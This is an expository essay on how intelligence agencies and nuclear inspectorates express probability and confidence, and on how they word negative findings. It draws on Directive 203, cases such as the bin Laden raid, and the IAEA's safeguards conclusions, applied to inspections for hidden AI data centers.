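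Numbers also sway readers, because people tend to take even a low number as a hint that the event will occur. Inspectors who replace "it is very unlikely that there is a hidden site" with "there is a 5 percent chance of a hidden site" might therefore make ministers more worried without changing their own estimate. They could write that there is a 5 percent chance of a hidden site and a 95 percent chance that there is none, which at least mentions both outcomes.

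Probability words can also imply how large an outcome is within its possible range. Dhami and Mandel say people tend to use "possible" and "unlikely" for outcomes at the far end of a range, and readers are somewhat aware of this. If an inspector writes that a country could possibly be hiding 50,000 H100-equivalents, a reader may infer that 50,000 is about the most it could hide. The inspector may have meant the figure only as an example.

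A minister may also have several reports to combine. *Combining probability forecasts* (Mislavsky, 2019) found that people tend to average numerical forecasts but count verbal ones, so two advisers who each say "likely" leave them thinking "very likely". Whether this is a mistake depends on how much evidence the reports share. If two agencies searched independently and each thinks a hidden site unlikely, the minister may well be right to think it even less likely. If both studied the same satellite images, the second report adds almost no evidence, and counting it makes the minister too sure.

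### The case for numbers

The case for writing "about 3 percent" instead of "almost no chance" depends on three premises: readers misread words, analysts can make finer distinctions than seven probability bands allow, and numbers don't lead officials to worse decisions. If all three are true, an agency that uses only words loses information without protecting anyone.

The evidence that readers misread probability words is strong because it covers American, Canadian, British and Dutch professionals as well as the public. Even people who write with these words interpret them inconsistently. Irwin and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, asked 41 intelligence analysts and a larger group of non-experts for their best, lowest and highest readings of "likely" and "unlikely", with other tasks in between. About a quarter of the analysts and over half of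 the non-experts contradicted themselves. The analysts were split about equally between preferring words and preferring numbers, but most thought numbers were more informative.

Numbers might mislead readers in a different way, so none of this proves that they are better. Critics worry about false precision, meaning that a reader who sees "3 percent" will assume that somebody measured it. An experiment on official statistics, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, offers some support for this. Participants rated a current statistic as no more uncertain with a numerical statement of uncertainty (3.70) than without one (3.72), but the rating rose to 4.54 with a verbal caveat. If the result carries over to intelligence reports, a number could express the doubt more exactly than words would, while leaving the reader less aware of it.

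When a unit of Canadian analysts began adding numbers to its reports, in a trial that ran from 2004 to 2011, some staff also feared that readers would think the numbers came from a scientific calculation. Wintle and colleagues quote a typical sentence, which described an offensive war as "very unlikely (1/10)". According to Barnes, who promoted the change, the staff got used to it, and the numbers made people more attentive to the judgments. Tenths avoid false precision quite well in the middle of the scale, but they would be a poor choice for a search that finds nothing, because a 4 percent chance of a hidden site rounds to 0/10, which looks like a guarantee that there is no site.

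Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested whether analysts can make finer distinctions than seven bands allow, or whether a difference such as that between 22 and 43 percent is just noise. They rounded 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament into bands like those that intelligence agencies use, and found that rounding made the forecasts less accurate.

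Rounding a forecaster's numbers can show whether their precision is informative. Suppose a forecaster gives some events 22 percent and an equal number of others 43 percent, and the events happen at those rates. On the American scale both groups are "unlikely", so a reader who takes the middle of the band will use 32.5 percent for all of them. A common measure of error is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Using 32.5 percent raises this error by about 0.011 on average, which is the square of 10.5 percentage points. If the forecaster had picked numbers at random within the band, rounding them would have reduced the error instead.

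The squared measure is less informative at the bottom of the scale. Rounding a correct 1 percent up to 3 percent adds only 0.0004 to the error, but a government deciding how much to spend looking for hidden sites might care a lot about a threefold difference in risk.

A more serious objection is that the forecasters found out the answers to their questions and could learn from their mistakes. Inspectors who put the chance of a hidden data center at 3 percent may never find out whether they were right, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to them. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, tested 1,894 national security officials and found flaws in their probability judgments, though two minutes of training improved their performance significantly.

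General Gray regretted not insisting on figures before the American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, according to a note in Friedman (2018), the published version of the tournament study. He was still troubled by this in 1977 because he thought a misreading of the word "fair", as the Joint Chiefs of Staff had used it, was one of the key misunderstandings in the project.

The remaining premise is that numbers don't lead officials to worse decisions, though a common fear is that they will make officials overreact or act too boldly. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested such fears in survey experiments with national security professionals. Participants who read numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions than those who read words, and more willing to gather further information. The choices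 were hypothetical, but this is one of the few studies of the kind of reader who uses these judgments.

Seeking more information does not always help. In an experiment that Dhami and Mandel describe, nearly half of the participants who saw a range of values waited for more information, even though waiting was costly and the information lost value over time. A government that responds to an estimate of "1 to 5 percent" with another six months of inspections might be making the same mistake.

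The professionals also did worse with numbers when they had to estimate the probabilities themselves, and using numbers magnified their overconfidence, particularly among those who were poor at the task. That is a reason to train the people who produce the numbers. It's also a reason for inspectors to give a number, since a minister who gets none may well make one up.

Bodenberger and Thommes tested overreaction to small chances with real money. They offered 200 British participants lottery tickets that paid 200 pence if they won, and asked for the lowest price at which each would sell. A ticket with a 1 percent chance of winning is worth 2 pence on average. People who read "1 percent" asked for 75 pence and people who read "exceptionally unlikely" asked for 76, so using a number neither reduced the overreaction nor made it worse. People with the best scores on a test of numerical skill asked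 for much less. Each lottery urn held only ten tickets, which may have made a 1 percent chance hard to imagine.

At higher probabilities, readers valued a prospect less when it was described in words, even if they understood the words. For a ticket worth 150 pence, people who read "likely" asked for 140 pence on average, and those who read "75 percent" asked for 154. That difference was only weakly significant. The gap was larger, about 23 pence, when the researchers counted only the "likely" readers who had translated the word more or less correctly. Readers seem to value the prospect less because they can't be sure what the word means.

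Another objection to numbers is that they can be quoted selectively. A politician who wants to leave the agreement could quote "a 3 percent chance that they are cheating" and omit everything around it. Numbers do seem to hold up better when people retell a message honestly. *Retelling Uncertainty* (Salmen, Dhami and Fiedler, 2021) studied how messages from official documents change when people pass them on, and found that numbers were more likely than words to be passed on accurately and without bias. That may not hold for a politician with a case to make, but words may give such a person more room to distort the message. It is easier to turn "very unlikely" into "they can't rule it out" than to turn 3 percent into 30. *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2024) found that people who want to persuade use words strategically in place of the estimates they have. In one of its two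 experiments, academic researchers described the results of economics papers to real government policymakers.

A thoughtful objection to giving ministers an exact probability is that it may not be what they need. Broniatowski (2019), in *Communicating Meaning in the Intelligence Enterprise*, applies a theory of risk communication in which the important thing to convey is the gist, or bottom-line meaning in context. Decision makers often lack the specialist knowledge to interpret a figure correctly. Someone who reads "3 percent" may not know whether that is alarming or about as good as verification ever gets. This problem justifies explaining the number but not omitting it. Inspectors could write that the chance was 10 percent before the search and is 3 percent now, and that another search of the same kind would barely reduce it.

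Agencies may also prefer words because they protect their reputations. When an event with a low forecast probability happens, forecasters who wrote "unlikely" lose more credibility than those who gave a low number. Collins and Mandel confirmed this, but found that forecasters who used words looked better when the event didn't happen. Few clean findings will ever be publicly shown to be wrong, so an inspectorate that cares mainly about its reputation might choose "very unlikely", even if its readers would learn more from "3 percent".

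## Confidence levels and how they differ from likelihood

A minister who reads that there is "about a 3 percent chance" of a hidden data center may understand the number but not know whether it comes from six months of inspections or a guess. American agencies try to convey this with a confidence level, a label of high, moderate or low for how well founded a judgment is. Readers often mistake the label for a probability, and the agencies have never fully agreed on what it should mean instead.

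The National Intelligence Council, which produces the agencies' joint estimates, prints the usual definitions in a box in its reports. In ODNI's *Iran* (2007), an estimate of that country's nuclear programme, high confidence generally means that the judgment rests on high-quality information, that the nature of the issue makes a solid judgment possible, or both. Moderate confidence means that the information is plausible and comes from credible sources, but isn't good enough or well enough corroborated for a higher level. Low confidence means that the information is questionable or too fragmented to support solid inferences, or that the analysts have significant concerns about their sources. The Council adds that even a high-confidence judgment may be wrong.

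The box gives no percentages for these levels because they describe the grounds for a judgment. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, illustrate the difference between confidence and likelihood with a shuffled pack of cards. The chance that the top card is black is one in two, that it is a diamond one in four, and that it is an ace one in thirteen. The probabilities differ, but all three estimates are equally well founded.

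The phrase about the nature of the issue allows high confidence even when analysts know very little about the particular case. Suppose a country's power stations can generate only 50 megawatts in total. An analyst with no sources there can still be highly confident that the country isn't running 100,000 H100 chips, which would draw about 70 megawatts.

### Why the two go in separate sentences

In Directive 203, ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, "to avoid confusion". The 2007 estimate had done this when it assessed "with low confidence that Iran probably has imported" some weapons-usable material. A reader might take "probably" to mean a chance of more than half, or might think that "low confidence" cancels it and leaves roughly an even chance or less.

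Under the directive, an analyst would have to write something like "It is very unlikely that the country has a hidden data center. We have low confidence in this judgment because our newest satellite images are eight months old." The first sentence is about the data center and the second is about the analyst's evidence, so the reader is less tempted to blend them into one number.

Senior officials had complained that confidence statements were confusing. In response, Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, issued guidance in 2013 telling the writers of the Council's products and of the President's Daily Brief to state probability and confidence separately. ODNI put the rule into the directive in 2015.

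The rule stops analysts from combining statements of confidence and likelihood but doesn't require them to write both. An analyst can still write "We assess with high confidence that the country has no hidden data center" and give no likelihood. A reader who needs a probability will probably infer one from "high confidence", since the sentence has nothing else to infer it from.

### From Iraq to four options

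The best-known example of this problem is the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, in which analysts judged with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes, and in some areas expanding them. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that the analysts could have meant a 90 percent chance, or a chance of about 60 percent that most of them agreed on. Before the war, few people asked which they meant. Michael Morell, later deputy director of the CIA, thought the analysts' biggest mistake was never rigorously asking themselves how confident they were.

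In a paper that ODNI released in June 2024, the National Intelligence University traces how the labels reached that point. In the 1950s and 1960s, analysts used "confidence" mostly for the margin of error around an estimated number, such as a figure for Soviet bloc production. Kent's essay on probability words doesn't discuss confidence, and official glossaries from the 1970s and 1980s don't define it. Explicit levels became more common in the estimates of the early 2000s, but without clear criteria. In 2004, partly because of the Iraq estimate, Congress ordered reviews that had to check whether intelligence products "properly caveat and express uncertainties or confidence in analytic judgments".

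ODNI's first version of Directive 203, in 2007, required analysts to state their level of confidence and explain the basis for it, but did not define the levels. Most agencies adopted the Council's three labels and then applied them differently. All gave most weight to source quality, but some also considered how many assumptions the judgment needed, how hard the question was, or how likely the target was to be deceiving them. Two agencies with the same evidence about a hidden data center could therefore give different levels, and a reader couldn't tell whether they disagreed about the evidence or only about the label.

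The university found that the 2015 revision didn't end the confusion. Agencies were still issuing new guidance in December 2018, a few months before the paper's information cutoff. It also noticed that analysts seemed to default to "moderate" for most products. This is understandable, since they may have to answer for a mistake if they write "high" and may lose readers if they write "low". But a label that appears on nearly every judgment carries very little information.

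The paper sets out four options. Agencies could reinforce the labels by agreeing on common definitions and testing them in a trial they have a real chance of failing. They could refine the labels by rebuilding the concept, replace them with some other way of conveying uncertainty, or do nothing. The university didn't choose an option and asked readers for their views. It noted that reinforcing the labels makes sense only if the concept is sound, and suspected that the concept was the problem.

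That suspicion seems right. Common definitions would stop agencies from using different criteria, but a single label would still have to summarise several things that don't always go together.

### What confidence could measure

Friedman and Zeckhauser split confidence into three attributes. They start by imagining an analyst who judges how plausible each probability from 0 to 100 percent is as the right estimate, given the evidence. Statisticians call this second-order uncertainty. An analyst might think 10 percent is the best estimate of the chance that there is a hidden data center, but consider 5 percent quite defensible and 60 percent absurd.

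The most familiar attribute is the reliability of the evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser measure it by how much a judgment depends on what the analyst believed before looking at the case. By this measure, the 17 percent that the woman's brother gave for the missing passport was unreliable, because he hadn't looked anywhere and based it entirely on what he already believed about her.

Another attribute is the range of reasonable opinion, meaning the spread of estimates that sensible people could defend. Good evidence often narrows this range, but not always. Climate scientists run detailed simulations and still get quite different figures from different models. Conversely, someone with very strong prior beliefs may see only one defensible answer despite having almost no evidence for it.

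The remaining attribute is responsiveness, or how far new information could move the estimate. This depends on what the analysts know and what collectors can do in the time available. An estimate of the chance of a war ten years from now may be highly speculative, but if another month of study wouldn't change it, it is the best anyone will get for now.

Suppose inspectors put the chance of a hidden data center at 10 percent. In the first case, they have used every method they have. In the second, new satellite images are due next week, which they expect to either raise their estimate to 50 percent or lower it to 2 percent. The chance of a rise must then be one in six, because the average of the two possible estimates, weighted by their chances, has to equal today's 10 percent. If the inspectors expected the images to raise the estimate on average, they should raise it now. A minister who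 has to decide today should treat the two cases alike, but one who can wait a week should wait in the second case and has no reason to in the first.

In *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2015) argue that confidence statements are most useful when they indicate how far new information could shift the estimate. They also argue that analysts can always condense a range of probabilities into a single figure without losing logically relevant information. If every value in a range of 5 to 15 percent is equally plausible, the range supports the same bets today as an estimate of 10 percent.

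Reliability still matters when a decision could harm others, even though it doesn't affect this kind of calculation. A jury shouldn't convict someone just because most people with the same background are guilty, and many people think governments need concrete evidence before they use force. In 2007, American analysts were virtually certain that a reactor at al-Kibar in Syria was part of a weapons programme. But Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, told President Bush that he had only low confidence in this judgment because he couldn't find the other parts of the programme. Bush decided not to strike, although Friedman and Zeckhauser note that he also had time to wait, as the reactor was years from producing weapons material. An AI inspectorate would face a similar problem if it wanted to accuse a state in public, because other governments would want evidence they could check, however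 sure the inspectors were.

### Sylvania and Freedonia

The National Intelligence University uses two imaginary countries to show how likelihood and confidence relate. It says analysts could plausibly have moderate confidence in the judgment "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow." But it calls "Sylvania almost certainly will invade Freedonia tomorrow" nonsensical if the analysts add that they have low confidence.

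The second pair does look absurd, but that is because invasions are very rare. If the chance that one country invades another on a given day is usually about one in 10,000, then reaching 95 percent takes evidence that is about 190,000 times more probable if an invasion is coming than if it isn't. Nobody could describe evidence that strong as fragmentary.

The same combination is reasonable when the prediction is reversed, as in "Sylvania almost certainly will not invade Freedonia tomorrow. We have low confidence in this judgment because we have no sources in Sylvania's army." Invasions are rare, so an analyst can be nearly certain of this without any evidence about Sylvania's plans.

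One could argue that this second judgment deserves high confidence, since the Council's box allows that label when an issue permits a solid judgment. The answer depends on which attribute the label describes. Confidence is low if the label describes the evidence about Sylvania. It is high if the label describes the range of reasonable opinion, because hardly anyone would defend an estimate of 30 percent. If the label describes responsiveness, confidence depends on whether a satellite that could photograph tanks near the border will pass over before tomorrow. A reader who sees only "low confidence" or "high confidence" can't tell which attribute the analyst meant.

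### Whether readers can keep them apart

Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether people can use the three attributes when they are stated explicitly. They gave 223 officers and civilian officials at the National War College three scenarios, including one about a proposed raid to free hostages. In that scenario, participants read that the chance the hostages were in a compound was either 60 or 75 percent. They also read whether the analysts had much reliable evidence, whether the analysts disagreed, and whether further investigation could change the assessment. The researchers varied each of these details at random.

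A higher probability, less disagreement and less prospect of change each increased participants' support for acting. More reliable evidence seemed to do so too, though that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The prospect of new information affected willingness to delay about twice as much as it affected any other answer, as one would hope.

More worryingly, participants were still more inclined to delay when analysts disagreed, even if the text said that more study was unlikely to change the assessment. They scored 5.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.3 without disagreement. Friedman and Zeckhauser regard this as a sensible two-step rule. But if waiting won't produce new information, disagreement among analysts is a poor reason to wait, unless a longer argument would settle it. A minister might ask for another round of inspections for the same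 reason, after hearing that inspectors disagree about a search that found nothing.

In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online made political forecasts and rated their confidence in three separate ways: how much reliable information they had, whether reasonable people could disagree, and whether further study could change their answer. They gave the same rating to all three only 17 percent of the time, and in a quarter of cases the ratings differed by at least three points on a five-point scale. How the ratings differed also depended on the question. For example, people thought their forecasts of Hillary Clinton's chances in the 2016 election rested on unusually good evidence, but also that others could reasonably disagree.

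These experiments show that people can keep likelihood apart from the attributes of confidence when each has its own sentence in plain words. They don't show that readers can tell which attribute an analyst means by "moderate confidence." In practice, senior officials' questions revealed confusion when likelihood and confidence shared a sentence, according to the National Intelligence University. Putting them in separate sentences may help, but replacing the confidence label with the reasons for it would probably help more.

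### Confidence as a weight

Jackisch (2026), of the Methodology Lab of the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, uses confidence differently in *From Outside View to Intelligence Estimate*. Jackisch observes that analysts often neglect base rates, meaning how often an event has happened in comparable cases. Under the proposed rule, analysts start with the base rate, and their confidence determines how far they move from it toward their own view of the case. That confidence depends on the quantity and quality of the evidence, the analyst's expertise, and how predictable the matter is. The customer receives one probability.

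The simplest version of such a rule is a weighted average. Suppose that 5 percent of states in comparable agreements have cheated, and an analyst who has studied one country puts its chance of cheating at 40 percent. With a weight of 0.2 for low confidence, the result is 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 5, or 12 percent. With a weight of 0.8 for high confidence, it is 33 percent. The higher weight changes the judgment from "very unlikely" to "unlikely" on the seven-term American scale.

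The rule also gives a sensible result after a poor search, because the probability stays close to the base rate, much as in the passport example. If the base rate is 10 percent and an inspector who has found nothing proposes 1 percent, a weight of 0.2 gives 8.2 percent.

But a plain average works badly for very rare events. If analysts are 97 percent sure that Sylvania will invade tomorrow, but their estimate deserves a weight of only 0.2, averaging it with a base rate of one in 10,000 gives about 19 percent, which is far too high for such weak evidence. Averaging the logarithms of the odds instead gives about 0.1 percent. The choice of method would matter for hidden data centers, since most of the probabilities should be low.

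Jackisch presents the rule as a practical habit for analysts and claims no mathematical novelty for it. The rule makes analysts write down a base rate and keeps each reader from discounting a number in their own way. But an analyst whose own estimate already takes the base rate into account would count it twice. Also, no AI agreement with inspections has a long record from which to calculate a base rate, so someone would have to decide whether nuclear safeguards, chemical weapons inspections or sanctions are the right comparison.

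A single number without a confidence level also hides the quality of the evidence. The 12 percent in the example could come from thin evidence, which new images would soon improve, or from excellent evidence about a state that really is slightly suspicious. A minister needs to know which it is before deciding whether to order more images.

### The search for bin Laden

In spring 2011, President Obama had to decide whether to raid a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where Osama bin Laden might have been living. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance at 95 percent, and Morell put it at 60. Kay's *The Point Of Probabilities* reports that most estimates were about 80 percent and that some were 40 percent or lower. Obama found the discussion confusing, even misleading, and treated the question as a coin flip.

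In an interview published by the public radio station WUSF (2014), Friedman argued that Obama, by settling on 50 percent, implicitly gave the most weight to the lowest and least credible estimates. Friedman would have had the analysts present one likelihood, a weighted average of their views, and state their confidence separately. Equal weights for estimates of 95, 80, 60 and 40 percent would give about 69 percent.

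An average makes sense here because the advisers were mostly interpreting the same evidence. If each had held independent evidence pointing to bin Laden, the combined probability should have been higher than the average. The spread also reflected a disagreement about how far to trust reasoning from circumstantial evidence, which more photographs of the compound might not have settled. When Obama asked why the figures differed, Morell explained that the counterterrorism staff trusted their methods after recent successes, while his own experience with Iraq had made him wary of circumstantial evidence.

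Obama had asked for more collection in autumn 2010. By the following spring, analysts had run out of practical ways to identify the occupants, and every week of delay increased the risk that they would leave. Friedman and Zeckhauser conclude that this loss of responsiveness was the only major element of the uncertainty that changed, and that it was the deciding factor. Outsiders can't confirm this, but it explains the timing better than a rise in the probability would. The raid found bin Laden, but that doesn't show that 95 percent was a better estimate than 60, since both made his presence more likely than not.

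### The split over Russia's aims

In January 2017, American intelligence agencies published an assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election that contains an unusually open disagreement about confidence. ODNI's *Background to "Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections"* (2017) states that the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) all judged that President Putin and his government "aspired to help" Donald Trump's chances when possible, but the CIA and FBI had high confidence in this judgment and the NSA had moderate confidence.

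None of the agencies attached a likelihood term to the judgment, so a reader can't tell whether the NSA thought it less probable than the others did or only less well supported. The agency's reasons fit both readings. The CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025) reports that the NSA and some other participants were uneasy about the limited sources and the lack of corroboration, which are concerns about evidence. They also cited "the possibility for an alternative judgment", which sounds more like a lower probability or a wider range of opinion.

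In a review that CIA director John Ratcliffe ordered in May 2025, the agency's reviewers agreed with the NSA. They found that the judgment relied on one highly classified report, whose quality they didn't dispute, and that "moderate" fitted Directive 203 better. They also criticised the drafters for leaving out credible reporting that Putin was more ambivalent, and the agency heads for involving themselves too heavily. They thought the main drafters had too little time to write the assessment, at less than a week. They nevertheless found the assessment as a whole defensible and much of its tradecraft robust.

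Their verdict on confidence depends heavily on the definition of high confidence. According to the annex to the 2016 assessment, high confidence generally indicates high-quality information "from multiple sources". The Council's 2007 box has no such requirement. Friedman and Zeckhauser think that a single decisive source can be enough, just as one credible eyewitness can justify a conviction. If the CIA's report was decisive, "high" was defensible under the 2007 wording. But one official observed that five people read a key clause in the report five ways, so it probably wasn't decisive.

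The Senate Intelligence Committee's earlier report, *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, was more favorable. It found that the disagreement was reasonable, transparent and openly debated, and that each side had justified its confidence level. The committee and the CIA's reviewers were partly answering different questions, since two analysts can both argue honestly for their confidence levels even if one level fits the written standard better.

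The public argument largely ignored these distinctions. In The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*, a former senior intelligence officer says that Ratcliffe presented the review as proof that officials had manipulated intelligence, although the review affirmed strong tradecraft and did not reject the finding of interference. Some readers took a criticism of one confidence level as a reason to doubt the whole assessment.

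### The strikes on Iran

The United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and President Trump said the strikes had obliterated them. Within days, news organisations reported on an early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency, which judged with low confidence that the strikes had set Iran's programme back by only a few months. Officials who defended the president's account, including Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, emphasised the low confidence when they dismissed the assessment.

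The label was reasonable for a judgment about underground sites that nobody had yet been able to inspect. It was a good reason to expect revisions and to avoid treating "a few months" as settled, but not to believe the opposite. If the early evidence was too thin to show that the damage was limited, it was also too thin to show that the sites were beyond repair, so officials who wanted to make the second claim needed other evidence.

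Lewis (2008) had predicted this use in *Estimative Language, Then and Now*, complaining that phrases such as "low confidence" served mostly as "a permission slip" for officials who wanted to disregard an estimate. Inspectors' findings could be used the same way. If inspectors report that a hidden data center is very unlikely but that they have low confidence in this judgment, a government that wants to keep the agreement can quote the likelihood, and one that wants to leave can quote the low confidence.

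Political pressure may also affect which confidence labels analysts choose. The former officer in The Contrarian expects analysts who fear reprisals to limit what they will assess with confidence. Curlee (2026) argues in *What They Want to Hear* that firings and withdrawn security clearances are teaching intelligence staff to stay silent. If so, a low-confidence label might sometimes reflect an analyst's career worries, and readers would have no way to tell.

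### Very unlikely, with low confidence

Lewis also raised a more basic objection, asking how evidence in which analysts have little confidence could make something probable. The same question applies to "very unlikely". But the probability may not come from that evidence. Saylor Academy gives the example of a casual football fan who doesn't know whom the New England Patriots are playing next, but thinks they are very likely to win because they usually do. Similarly, a doctor can say before running any tests that a patient is very unlikely to have a rare disease.

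An inspectorate could therefore coherently judge a hidden data center very unlikely and have low confidence in that judgment. But it would have to start with a low probability, because a weak search barely lowers it. An inspector who started at 50 percent and ended at "very unlikely" after such a search has made a mistake.

Low confidence in an estimate matters most to a reader whose initial estimate was different. Suppose one inspectorate has hardly searched but puts the chance of cheating at 10 percent because states rarely cheat on such agreements. A second inspectorate started at 50 percent, ran a search with an 89 percent detection probability, found nothing, and also arrived at 10 percent. A distrustful government that started at 50 percent should accept the second figure if it accepts the account of the search. It has almost no reason to adopt the first, which reflects little except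 another government's trust.

It is usually wrong to adjust a probability because it was given with low confidence, for example by moving it towards 50 percent, because careful analysts have already included their doubts. If they think the right figure is probably 2 percent, but see a one-in-five chance that it should be 30, they ought to report 7.6 percent. Raising this again would count the same doubt twice. Readers often can't tell whether the analysts made this adjustment, so it is worth asking them. The CIA case study *The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities* supports stating explicit probabilities even with low confidence, which at least gives readers a number to ask about.

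Once the analysts have answered, the minister can use the 10 percent estimate for any decision that can't wait. If a decision can wait, the minister should ask which new evidence could change the estimate most, how soon it could arrive and what harm the delay could do. Waiting a week for satellite images of the military bases may well be worthwhile. If the analysts can think of no evidence that would change their estimate, their low confidence is no reason to delay, and the minister has to decide whether a 10 percent chance of a hidden site is tolerable.

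## How agencies and inspectorates word a negative finding

Inspectorates hardly ever give a minister a figure like 10 percent. When they have searched and found nothing, they choose from a small set of sentences, and intelligence agencies have their own set. Many of these sentences sound alike to an outsider, but a later discovery would prove only some of them false.

### Four sentences that sound alike

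Suppose the inspectors in the AI example finish their six-month inspection and submit their report. A year later, a defector leads journalists to a hidden data center with 20,000 H100-equivalents that was running throughout the inspection. Whether the report was false depends on how the inspectors worded their finding.

| Sentence | What its authors must have done | Does the discovery make it false? |
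|---|---|---|
| We found no evidence of hidden data centers. | Nothing in particular | No |
| We completed our checks and found no indication of hidden data centers. | Finished a set of checks and followed up anything odd | No, unless they skipped a check or ignored a sign |
| We conclude that there are no hidden data centers. | Decided that the checks support a claim about the country | Yes |
| We cannot conclude that there are no hidden data centers. | Compared the evidence with a standard and found it short | No |

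"We found no evidence" is a weak claim, because an agency that never searched could truthfully make it. It also doesn't specify what would have counted as evidence. Inspectors might disagree, for example, about whether a rumour passed on by an engineer is evidence or gossip.

"We completed our checks and found no indication" is a claim about the inspectors' own work, and other governments can test it by asking for the list of checks. An indication is just a sign worth following up, so finding none after a proper search is a stronger claim than finding no evidence. Adding "credible" weakens the claim, since inspectors could also write "no credible indications" if they had received several signs and disbelieved them.

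"We conclude that there are none" is the only one of the four wordings that makes a claim about the country itself. An agency that uses it thinks its checks would probably have found a hidden data center, and the discovery of a single one can prove the agency wrong.

An agency that writes "We cannot conclude" is saying only that the evidence falls short of some standard. It might privately put the chance of a hidden site at 2 percent or at 60 percent. The evidence could fall short because the government denied it access or because a flood destroyed the customs records. Many readers will still take the phrase as an accusation.

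### The IAEA's ladder of conclusions

The IAEA has written rules for when it may use each wording. According to its *Drawing safeguards conclusions*, before drawing a conclusion the agency must have done enough inspection work in a state, evaluated all the relevant information it has, dealt with any anomalies, and judged whether anything it saw amounts to a safeguards concern. The conclusion it may then draw depends on which agreements the state has accepted, because these determine what inspectors could have seen. JAEA, Japan's state nuclear research body, gives the number of states at each level for 2024.

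| What the state has accepted | What the IAEA must have found | What it concludes | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and additional protocol, with all evaluations complete | No indication of diversion, of undeclared production at declared sites, or of undeclared material or activities | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 75 |
| Comprehensive agreement and additional protocol, with the evaluation of undeclared activities still under way | No indication of diversion or of undeclared production at declared sites | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 61 |
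| Comprehensive agreement only | No indication of diversion or of undeclared production at declared sites | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 31 |
| Agreement covering specific items | No indication that anyone diverted or misused those items | Those items remained in peaceful activities | 3 |
| Voluntary offer by a nuclear-weapon state | No indication that material left safeguards without a declaration | Material in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or left safeguards as the agreement allows | 5 |
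| Comprehensive agreement with an outdated protocol for small quantities | (not applicable) | No conclusion | 15 |

The IAEA's conclusions about the eight states with item-specific agreements or voluntary offers can be true but narrow. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, accept checks on particular facilities and materials. The five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers offer some civilian facilities, and the IAEA had selected ten of these in 2024. All eight states have nuclear weapons or almost certainly do, but the IAEA can still report each year that what it checked remained in peaceful activities.

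A comprehensive agreement obliges a state to declare all its nuclear material. Inspectors compare the state's accounts with their own measurements to check whether anyone has diverted declared material or secretly used a declared plant to make more. If they find no indication of either, the IAEA concludes that *declared* material remained in peaceful activities. That wording does not rule out a secret programme. Before 1991, inspectors regularly confirmed Iraq's declared material while it built a secret enrichment programme, partly in buildings at the research centre they were visiting.

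States negotiated the additional protocol largely in response. It obliges a government to report on things such as uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture of centrifuge parts, and it lets inspectors visit more places at short notice. According to the IAEA's *Nuclear Safeguards Conclusions Presented in 2016 Safeguards Implementation Report* (2017), only states with both agreements give the agency enough information and access for credible assurance that nothing undeclared exists. The agency can then look for signs of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. While it is still looking, the state gets the lesser conclusion. Once the agency finishes and finds no such signs, it can draw the broader conclusion that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities.

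The work can take years. Japan's additional protocol came into force in December 1999, and the country first received the broader conclusion for 2003. Japan has received it every year since, according to a June 2026 paper from its Nuclear Regulation Authority. For 2025, 138 states had both agreements, one more than for 2024, according to the same paper. The number with the broader conclusion stayed at 75, up from 69 in 2016.

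A state can also lose a safeguards conclusion without doing anything wrong or changing anything. For 2023, the IAEA drew the conclusion about declared material for all 45 states that had only a comprehensive agreement, but for 2024 it did so for only 31. The other 14 had an old version of the small quantities protocol, which spares countries with little or no nuclear material from most reporting and inspection. The IAEA (2025) explained that, because so much time had passed since its board replaced that version in 2005, it was "no longer able to draw a safeguards conclusion" for states that kept it.

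The agency had drawn the broader conclusion for Ukraine before Russia's invasion. For 2025 it again couldn't, because the war prevents inspectors from verifying some of the material Ukraine had declared. The European Union noted that the agency had nevertheless found no indications that would give rise to a proliferation concern. A finding of "no indication" is therefore not enough for the broader conclusion unless the agency has also completed its checks.

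### From "no indication" to "all nuclear material"

The IAEA uses the words "on this basis" to move from "we found no indication", a claim about what inspectors found, to "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities", a claim about a country. This step relies on the unstated premise that a secret programme would probably have left some sign that the agency's checks would pick up. The additional protocol makes the premise more plausible, because a programme has to escape many more kinds of check. Without the protocol the premise is weak, so the agency won't take the step.

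The premise is about probability, but the agency attaches no probability to the conclusion. One reason is that it would need a prior for each state and a detection probability for undeclared sites, which nuclear inspectorates had long thought impossible to quantify. Suppose the checks would reveal a secret programme 60 percent of the time. A clean result then leaves about a 0.8 percent chance of a programme in a state with a prior of 2 percent, and about a 15 percent chance in a state with a prior of 30 percent. If the agency published such figures, it would have to tell one member government that it had initially considered that state fifteen times as likely as its neighbour to have a secret programme. Using the same wording for both governments avoids that argument.

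The broader conclusion also lets the agency cut routine inspections of some declared material, under a regime called integrated safeguards. Of the 75 states that had the conclusion in 2024, 71 were under this regime. The reasoning is that a state with no secret plant for processing declared material couldn't quickly turn it into a weapon. A mistaken conclusion could therefore make it easier for a state to divert declared material as well.

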